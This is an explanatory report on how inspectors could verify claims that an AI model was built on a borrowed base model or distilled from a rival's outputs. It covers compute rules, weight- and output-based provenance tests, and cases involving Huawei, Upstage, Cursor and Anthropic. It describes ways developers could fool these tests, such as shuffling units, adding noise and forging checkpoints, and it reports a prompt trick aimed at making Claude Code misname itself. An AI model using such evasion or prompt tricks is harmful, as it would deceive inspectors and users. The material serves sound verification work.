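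Better algorithms and distillation can also be hard to tell apart. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public text from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The experiments used tiny training runs and covered only pretraining, the main training stage, so they do not refute the sixfold estimate. But they suggest that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. A developer can improve its data by having another company's model write or sort it, so a developer that credits better data for its progress may be describing distillation.

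A recent disclosure by the AI company Anthropic makes the algorithmic explanation harder to dismiss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this to fast algorithmic progress. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

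The disclosure also shows that the comparison models can be an unreliable baseline. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on that post, had guessed that Anthropic trained an earlier generation of its Opus models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks some of them took less than 10²⁶. If an inspector had relied on the old guess, a rival that matched those models with 10²⁶ operations would have seemed to be hiding two-thirds of its training compute.

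Developers can also add ability after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. But large amounts of reinforcement learning would add to the compute used, so a developer giving this explanation would still have to show that it had declared that training.

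Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. This suggests a check on some claims of distillation. If a developer says it did little pretraining and then distilled most of the model's abilities from a teacher, a copy saved before the distillation should predict text rather poorly. If that copy already does as well as models from much larger runs, distillation isn't the main source of the model's abilities. Inspectors would have to test all the models on the same text, because companies use different datasets to measure loss. The check would fail if the developer had mixed the teacher's text into pretraining from the start.

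### How do rules count borrowed compute?

The answer varies, so the same model could be legal under one set of rules and banned under another.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest treating a language-generating model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations. Under the guidelines, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it changes the model significantly. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original compute. The 1.3% in the example is far below that threshold.

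PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the EU's compute count includes generating synthetic data, so in distillation the text the teacher generates would count along with the student's own training. It is less clear whether the teacher's training counts. A few months before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos noted that the AI Act did not clarify whether to count reuse when the starting model was itself below the threshold.

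California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model built on a borrowed base that took 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train therefore exceeds the threshold, however little training the borrower added.

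It is less clear whether the borrower has duties under SB 53. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, quotes the law as covering those who have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and it is debatable whether a short period of further training counts. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most of the law's requirements also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

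The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. Any other training above 10²² needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. The table applies the three sets of rules to the worked examples.

| Rules | Trained from scratch | Borrowed base, trained further | Distilled into a new model |
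|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose, just below the systemic-risk line | Borrower probably has no provider's duties | General-purpose, below the systemic-risk line |
| California's SB 53 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Banned | Banned | Needs advance approval |

The draft is most lenient toward distillation because its limits apply to training runs, and a teacher model is not being trained when it generates text. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold allowance, the student's 9 × 10²³ operations would count as up to 9 × 10²⁴, which would close much of this gap.

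Only some of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared specify a compute threshold. If an agreement limited new training runs but set no separate limit on further training, a developer could keep improving a borrowed base model in steps and argue that no single step was a large run.

Better records of how AI companies use their compute would help. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose this use and that an independent auditor check the figures. Their sample disclosure lists the compute used to serve customers and how much of it produces output that the company also trains on. An entry like this could reveal that a company is distilling its own models, which might otherwise look like serving customers. It would be less useful for identifying text a developer bought from another company.

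### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

A state that blames contamination is claiming that the suspicious trace is of no use to it. If Iran's highly enriched particles came from Pakistani centrifuge parts, Iran had some contaminated equipment but no meaningful amount of highly enriched uranium. A developer whose borrowing claim is true, however, still has a working model with all the abilities that worried the inspectors.

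Borrowing is therefore more like importing enriched uranium than like being contaminated by uranium dust. An import can explain why a state has the material but no enrichment plant, but the state still has the material and has to declare it.

How much the explanation excuses depends on the agreement's purpose. Proof of borrowing resolves the suspicion if the main purpose is to find hidden data centres and undeclared runs. It resolves very little if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because compute was only a proxy for ability. Scher and colleagues propose a compromise. They count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights are public. Their draft is meant to prevent large modifications instead.

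Contamination can also happen without anyone noticing, so Iran could plausibly say that it did not know where its parts had come from. A developer chooses its base model or teacher, so it should have the downloaded files, training records, and bills or logs for the teacher's text. If it could not name the source, that would count heavily against it. The exception is text by other models that a developer collects from the web by accident, which is much closer to contamination. Such text might leave another model's habits of phrasing in the new one, but it is unlikely to explain a 75-fold gap.

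Inspectors of AI models would also lack some of the physical checks that helped the IAEA. When Iran dissolved its uranium metal at Esfahan, the agency could compare the amount in the tank with the amount Iran had declared. Copying a model's weights takes nothing away from the original, so inspectors would have no amounts to compare. Iran could repaint a workshop, but it couldn't change the isotopes in a particle that inspectors had already collected. A developer could keep training a suspicious model before handing it over, to try to hide where it came from.

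### Admitting one breach to deny another

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer that gave the borrowed-base explanation would still be admitting a violation. To deny a run nine times the main limit, it would have to admit to further training of 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which is 20% over the limit for existing models. Inspectors should look closely at declarations that fall barely within a limit, because the developer could claim to have used 160 billion tokens instead of 200 billion, which would bring the figure just under 10²³. Even then, it would have needed advance approval.

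Better algorithms might not be an innocent explanation either. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that limits training compute and also restricts research that would make the limit less effective. A developer that claimed to have discovered how to train 75 times more efficiently would be admitting to such research, unless it made the discovery before the agreement began.

A developer that borrows a model may also break other rules by stealing the weights, ignoring a licence, or distilling a model whose owner forbids it. These are offences against the owner, and an inspectorate concerned with hidden training might have no power to punish them.

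A developer could admit a small offence to hide a larger one, as Syria may have done with its yellowcake experiments. According to PPC Land, the maximum EU fine for general-purpose models is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer facing that fine might prefer to admit breaking another company's terms of service.

Inspectors should therefore reach separate conclusions about the borrowing and the hidden training run, as the IAEA did about Iran's HEU particles and its unreported nuclear work. A developer could prove that it borrowed its base model and still face a penalty for training that model further without permission.

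## Can tests show that a model was built on another developer's base model?

Tests can usually show this if a verifier can compare the weights of both models. Much of a base model's internal structure survives even a lot of further training, and the best tests rarely mistake an unrelated model for a descendant. Some tests need only the suspect model's outputs, and they work best when the original developer knows the order of the base model's training data. But a positive result shows only that two models share an origin, not how much training the borrower added, which an inspector looking for a hidden training run also needs to know.

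### Why a base model leaves a lasting trace

A language model is a stack of layers, each with thousands of hidden units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, using its own weights, and passes the result on. A programmer can reorder the units in a layer, along with all their connections, without changing the model's answers.

Developers set the weights at random before training, so the job each unit ends up doing depends on chance. Two developers who train the same design on the same text will therefore get models with differently arranged units. Further training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Rearranging the units would not improve those predictions, so training does not push the units toward a new arrangement.

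In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) make a more general version of this argument that also covers rotations of a model's internal coordinates. The argument is not exact for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, but they found that the structure survived in models trained on trillions of additional tokens.

Light fine-tuning barely changes a model's weights. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared models' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for lists that have nothing in common. One fine-tuned model scored 0.9998 against its base, Llama 2, while two unrelated models of the same shape scored 0.003.

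### A test with a known false-positive rate

A high similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how high unrelated models can score. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate this by shuffling a model's interchangeable hidden units. Before training, every order of the units is equally likely, and ordinary training treats a unit the same way regardless of its position. The same training was therefore equally likely to produce the shuffled copy.

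The simplest version of the test measures the similarity between the claimed base and the suspect model, then shuffles the base's units many times and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the real order should do no better than the shuffled ones, except by luck. The p-value is the probability of a match at least this good between unrelated models:

p = (1 + shuffled copies that match at least as well) / (1 + all shuffled copies).

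With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version can go much lower:

1. Compare every hidden unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether units tend to be paired with units in the same position, and convert the result into a p-value.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

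If a layer had only five units, one model's units could be paired with another's in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so unrelated models would match in every position less than 1% of the time. A layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, which is why the p-values for real descendants are so small.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The faster test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third of Llama 2's original total. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B.

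They then trained two models on the same data and with the same design, but with different random starting weights. The p-values were spread out, as expected for unrelated models, so the shared data did not cause a false match.

The verifier controls the false-positive rate by choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, about one in a thousand unrelated pairs will seem related. A verifier who compares a model with 100 unrelated bases at that threshold has almost a 10% chance of at least one false match, and should lower the threshold to account for the number of comparisons. The guarantee on the false-positive rate depends on how the developer trained the first model, but the verifier doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the second.

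A small p-value also doesn't prove that one developer built on the other's model. Two models that began from the same random weights would be related in this sense even if neither developer had used the other's training. And the test cannot tell whether one model was built on the other or both were built on a third, so two models that both descend from Llama 2 will match each other.

### Shuffling, pruning and merging

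A developer can easily defeat the faster test by fine-tuning a borrowed model and then shuffling its hidden units. The shuffling doesn't change how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test for layers in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. The test pairs the hidden units of one model with those of the other, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related.

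This version loses the mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated model pairs were distributed much like true p-values. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of the model's 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch. It also works on pruned models, which developers have made smaller by removing layers or units. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta probably used to build Llama 3.2-3B.

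Zhang and Goldstein's method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. To make a match harder to detect, they deleted the embeddings of a small Qwen model and trained new ones with a different vocabulary. The method found no significant match after 1.6 billion tokens of training but a very strong one after 3.3 billion, presumably because the new embeddings had to work with the model's original layers.

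Researchers also tried to hide a model's origin by adding random noise to its embeddings. With noise as large as the weights themselves, Llama 3.2-3B scored close to chance on a multiple-choice exam, but the match remained almost perfect.

Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. Developers often merge models by taking something close to a weighted average of their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate each parent's share if they have a list of candidates. For a model whose creator had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, they estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. Without the right candidates, the method can attribute shares to more distant ancestors instead. Their general scanner found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer had built by stacking copied layers of a Mistral model. Zhang and Goldstein's method did find the copied layers, so one failed test is weak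 evidence that a model is original.

These results do not rule out that a determined developer could hide a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they do not claim that their tool would withstand very large-scale retraining.

### Tests that need only a model's outputs

Many companies offer access to a model without releasing its weights. Comparing the answers of two such models is a poor test of whether one was built on the other, because unrelated models often give similar answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the predictions of some unrelated models were closer to Llama 2's than those of Code Llama, which was built on Llama 2.

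Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a better clue in the order of the base model's training data. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the base's developer shuffled the data, as is common, the order is random, and an unrelated model should predict the later passages no better than the earlier ones.

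The verifier samples passages from the base model's training data and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the verifier uses an unrelated model to adjust for this. The verifier then checks whether the suspect model predicts passages better if they came later in the base model's training.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make it convincing. If there is no real connection, a correlation computed from n passages typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. For a million passages that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten times larger than chance typically produces.

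Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In the three weakest results for Pythia, fine-tuning had hidden the origin of small models but had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also worked on an OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the passages in the test. The p-value was still below 10⁻⁴, though the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

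Testing is much harder when the verifier has only text that the suspect model has already written. One version of the test needs just a few hundred tokens, but the verifier has to repeat the last part of the base model's training several times with the data in a different order. In experiments with very small models, this version lost its power after the borrower fine-tuned on just 1% as many documents as the base was originally trained on.

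Other output tests do not require the training order. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports how one of them performed on 176 models. It found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The likelihood ratio for a match is therefore

(146 / 160) / (1 / 2,400) ≈ 2,200.

That is strong evidence, but the estimate is rough because it depends on a single false match. It may also be too high for models that resemble each other more than those in this sample. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a weaker test based on which tokens models assign the highest probabilities. Given one related and one unrelated pair of models, it would rank the related pair higher about 86% of the time.

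### The accusation against Huawei

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary within each layer's attention matrices, which control how a model relates words to one another. It plotted this spread from the first layer to the last and compared the curves of different models. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

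Another clue for the accusers was a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as Zhang (2025) reported. A former employee also alleged that Huawei had reused parts of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Huawei's research lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own chips. It also said it had referred to other open-source code, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported. That could explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse code without reusing weights, but not the correlation.

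The correlation is suspicious but not conclusive. Yoon and colleagues' main comparison covered 12 models, or 66 pairs, which is too few to show how often unrelated models would score 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, and similar training methods might explain part of that. The four attention matrices also aren't independent pieces of evidence, since the same design or training method could shape all of them.

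The dispute was never clearly resolved. The technology news site The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis, and Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin. Because Huawei and Alibaba released their weights, independent researchers could publish a full comparison using several tests with known error rates.

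### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026 the head of a Korean AI company accused another, Upstage, of copying and fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had developed its model, Solar Open 100B, for a government project that required participants to train models from scratch. According to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends*, the accuser pointed to a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer.

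This number sounds damning, but unrelated models can easily produce it. Developers usually set all LayerNorm weights to 1 before training, and many stay positive and fairly close together. For two unrelated lists of such weights with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s, the cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + s²).

If s is 0.18, the result is 0.97. The similarity comes almost entirely from the shared average, and it would fall to about zero if the analyst first subtracted that average from both lists.

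Training can also create more complicated patterns that unrelated models share. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found one such pattern in the products of certain weight matrices and removed it before testing for ancestry. Their corrected score separated descendants from independent models in all benchmark comparisons, though these used GPT-2 and other small networks. In Zhang and Goldstein's example, a rival method scored some layers of two unrelated models, from the Llama and Qwen families, above 0.9.

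On 2 January Upstage held a public session for about 70 industry and government officials. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, denied the accusation and presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to Digital Today. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* later reported that the dispute was over. The similarity score was weak evidence from the start, and Upstage could answer it with records that Huawei is not reported to have released.

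Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error a lineage test can make, so they set a high threshold for declaring a match, which is sensible in a plagiarism dispute. But a developer accused of a hidden training run would want a match, because it would support the claim that it built on another developer's base model. A false positive could then clear a guilty developer.

### Descent does not show how little was added

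In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2 without saying whose base model it had used. *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that Cursor then confirmed it had built on Kimi. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor's use was part of an "authorized commercial partnership". The dispute was therefore over whether Cursor had disclosed its base model, and Cursor's confirmation settled where the model came from.

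According to Cursor executive Lee Robinson, whom eWeek cites, Kimi's original training accounted for roughly 25% of the total compute used to make Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used

0.75 / 0.25 = 3

times as much compute as the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would leave the total less certain. For the next version, Composer 2.5, which started from the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% of the total, or almost six times the base's compute.

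A lineage test could therefore correctly match Composer 2 to its base model even though Cursor did most of the training. A developer with a secret data centre could exploit this by starting from a public base model, training it much further there and then pointing to the base to explain the final model's abilities.

The strength of the match does not show how much training followed. In Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with new embeddings, the match became stronger as training continued. The distance between the two models' weights is a better guide, but it depends on the size of each update as well as the number of updates. Reinforcement learning makes the amount of training even harder to estimate, because a model can use a lot of compute attempting tasks, and the attempts themselves do not change its weights.

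A developer could also fake part of the evidence by copying only some components from a public base model. Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares its embeddings and some other components with a Mistral model, but not the rest. Such a model could look like an ordinary descendant if a verifier tested only the embeddings. The verifier should test every layer, then check whether the base model was already good enough to account for most of the new model's abilities.

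### What training logs and checkpoints can add

Training logs record which data the model was trained on, how well it predicted that data and how the developer adjusted the training. Together with checkpoints, they let a verifier follow the model's development instead of judging only the finished model.

A developer that claims to have trained from scratch should have an early checkpoint that predicts text badly, followed by others that gradually improve. If the developer had started from someone else's base model, its real first checkpoint would already predict text well. A developer that claims to have started from another developer's base model should be able to show a first checkpoint identical to that model. Its logs should then cover all the training since, so that the verifier can calculate the added compute.

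Developers can forge these records by adding noise to a finished model until it performs badly, then presenting the result as an early checkpoint. The noise experiment suggests that this fake could still pass a lineage test against the finished model. Forging a whole series of checkpoints, each produced from the previous one by real training, is much harder. The verifier can choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from one checkpoint with the logged data and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Small differences between computers may prevent an exact match, but a large gap would need an explanation. Showing files to an audience, as Upstage did, is weaker evidence than a rerun by an outside group.

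The verifier must choose which intervals to rerun, since a developer could otherwise leave out the one that contains the undeclared training. Even then, a rerun shows only that the logged data could have produced the next checkpoint. The developer might also have done other work, such as failed experiments, that left no trace in the final model.

The training-order test can also check the logs. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to a popular research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, whose developers reported training it on a version of a dataset with duplicates removed. The results strongly suggested that the developers had used the original version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. A verifier could similarly check whether a model's memorization of its training data is consistent with the order in the developer's logs.

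### When the claimed base is secret

If a developer says it built on another company's unreleased model, under a private licence or after a leak, the verifier cannot download that base model and compare the weights. The simplest solution is for the base model's owner to run the test on its own premises while the verifier watches, so that the verifier learns the result without taking a copy of the weights.

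If the borrower kept the original file, the verifier can compute a hash of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The owner computes the hash of its own copy, and if the two hashes match, the borrower had the genuine base. The verifier can then compare the borrower's copy with the new model.

The owner could also share only a small part of its information. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints are about 1.5 MB, compared with roughly 15 GB for the full weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the training order for only some of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. The verifier could then query the new model without seeing the base.

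Both methods require trust in the owner. An owner who wanted to help the borrower could query the new model, sort the articles by how well it predicts them and present that as the training order. It could also alter a copy of the new model and claim that the copy was the older base. To prevent this, owners could deposit hashes of their weights and training order with a neutral body when they finish training. If an owner deposited the hashes before the borrower began its work, it could not have fabricated the weights or training order to fit the new model.

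The owner may also want to deny a true match, for example to hide a leak or an illegal sale. The verifier should then look for records held by others. For instance, Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, and such a company might have bills and logs showing which model a customer trained and for how long. If neither the owner nor any third party will help, and the borrower has no dated copy of the base model, the claim remains unverified, like Syria's claim about the missiles.

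## Can tests show that a model learned from another model's outputs?

Tests can often identify the teacher if the verifier has an earlier version of the student or records of who queried the teacher. Tests on the finished student alone are much less reliable, partly because developers can accidentally collect AI-written text, which the web is full of. In 2026 Anthropic used its access records to accuse several Chinese developers of distillation, and US agencies made similar accusations. But a developer that distilled another company's model may also have done a large training run of its own.

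### What a student can learn from text

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. If the student's developer can see all these probabilities, it can train the student to reproduce them. A common measure of how far the student still is from the teacher is

sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every token.

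Companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text. This gives a student model only the token that the teacher model picked at each point, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives an unusual word a probability of 0.1%, a developer with access to the probabilities can read that figure directly. A developer with only the text would need about 100,000 samples from the same point to estimate it to within roughly 10%.

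Text also doesn't show how the teacher's hidden units are arranged, so if the student started from its own random weights, a lineage test should find nothing, however much the student learned from the teacher. The verifier has to compare the models' behaviour instead, but two models may also write alike because they learned from the same textbooks, or because both developers crawled web pages containing a third model's answers. Training on AI text collected from the web is the closest AI counterpart to buying a machine part with uranium dust on it.

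### Style, shared errors and names

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, and that models distilled from them pick up this trait. A model could also pick it up from web text, since such characters survive when people paste an answer into a blog post.

General similarity is a poor guide to which model another model learned from. Rawat and colleagues distilled small models from three known teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. They tried to pick each student's teacher from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Comparing the meaning of the answers identified the teacher every time when it was a Llama model, 17% of the time when it was Qwen, and never when it was GPT-OSS. A method that tends to pick Llama, whichever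 model was the teacher, would produce much the same results.

Shared errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because unrelated models also make many of the same errors. Two models that both get a four-option question wrong would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that in one leaderboard's data, models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. An odd, specific mistake, such as a reference to a book that does not exist, is better evidence, unless someone has already copied it onto the web.

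A model sometimes identifies itself as a rival model. This is weak evidence, because the web contains many pasted conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself. A prompt can also change the name a model gives. According to a September 2026 advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese developer MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into identifying itself as a MiniMax product.

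A tester who queries a model through its developer's service may be receiving a rival model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot AI silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. If so, anyone who studied Kimi's style through that service might have been studying Claude's. Verifiers should therefore run the suspect model's weights on their own computers.

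### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues got much better results by using a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student from before the suspected distillation. They have each candidate teacher answer the same questions, and measure how well the student and the reference predict those answers. The score for a teacher is

score = reference's loss − student's loss,

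where a lower loss means better prediction. In this invented example, the raw loss and the score point to different teachers:

| Candidate teacher | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The student predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did the reference model, which suggests that B's text is easier to predict. Compared with the reference, the student has improved far more on A's answers, so A is the more likely teacher.

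With this score, the researchers identified the correct teacher for all the students they had distilled. Using the student's raw loss instead, they identified the teacher for 29% of the Llama-taught students and none of the others. They conclude that one of the candidates was the teacher only if the same candidate beats the second-best score by a set margin on two different sets of questions.

These experiments covered the simplest case, in which one teacher supplies the text for the last stage of training. In real cases, the teachers may have learned from each other. When Rawat and colleagues tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba may have used R1's outputs, or both developers may have used text from a third model.

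This test can give misleading results if the reference is a generation older than the student, because the developer may have trained the student on a newer web crawl, which would contain more AI text. The safest reference is a checkpoint saved just before the suspected stage, though the verifier would first have to confirm that it is genuine.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimate an error rate by training comparison models. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen model's reasoning and 50 on reference answers alone, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The two groups overlapped heavily on a single question but separated completely across 500 questions, where the test caught every distilled suspect without flagging an independent one. Paraphrasing the Qwen model's reasoning weakened the signal, but the test still caught suspects trained on the paraphrases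 at a looser threshold.

The test flagged none of the 50 independent models, but its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. A bigger limitation is that none of those models had learned from anyone's written-out reasoning. The experiment did not include a model that had picked up reasoning from the web or from a different teacher, and such a model might look more like the distilled group.

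A related method can help identify which questions a developer used. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled model chooses more of its tokens with near certainty when it answers a question from its distillation data. This shows that the model is familiar with the question, but it could also have seen the question on a web page.

### Planted marks and hidden traits

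A teacher's owner can plant evidence in advance by watermarking its text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Nobody would notice this when reading, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text should contain about 50%. For n tokens, the number of standard deviations above that is roughly

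2 × (share of favoured tokens − 0.5) × √n.

If 52% of 10,000 tokens come from the favoured half, the z-score is 4, and chance would produce a score at least that high about once in 30,000 tries. A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up a weaker version of the same preference, but Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can often weaken or remove it.

If the owner watermarks everything the teacher writes, a student could also pick up the mark from web pages that quote the teacher. The owner could avoid this by using a separate mark for suspicious accounts. The US agencies already recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training, and the same alterations could carry a secret mark. A student with that mark would be unlikely to have picked it up by accident, unless someone had published the marked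 responses.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

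The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers also proved that if the two share the same starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Stray web text is unlikely to leave this trace, because the student would need a lot of text from a single related model. But the trace is of little use against a developer that distilled a rival's model into a new model of its own. Where the trace appears, it suggests a shared base, which a lineage test can check more directly.

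### The teacher's access logs

The IAEA's case that Iran's highly enriched uranium came from abroad became much stronger once it had parts from the supplier. In a distillation dispute, the comparable evidence is the teacher model's access logs, which record each account's prompts, the model's answers and the time of each exchange. Training on AI text from the web adds no entries to these logs, so they are the best way to distinguish deliberate distillation from accidental exposure.

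In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

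The MiniMax case is the most convincing because Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic therefore could not have started from the finished model and searched its logs for anything that seemed to fit. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI also accused Chinese firms of wide-scale distillation early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security, a US law and policy journal, writes that in 2024 Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's service.

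Logs identify the accounts that requested text, but those accounts may not belong to the company that ends up with it. Many requests pass through resellers that mix different customers' traffic. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says another company, SenseTime, bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded from Claude's users. In such a case, the logs would show ordinary customers, and the evidence of distillation would be in a record of the sale.

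Counts therefore depend on how the accuser assigns traffic. In a letter to US lawmakers described by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba's operators between 22 April and 5 June. In September it put the total for May to July at over 151 million. If the first count was complete, at least 122 million of these came in the 56 days after 5 June, an average of 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Traffic may have grown that much, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But Anthropic may also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after the first count.

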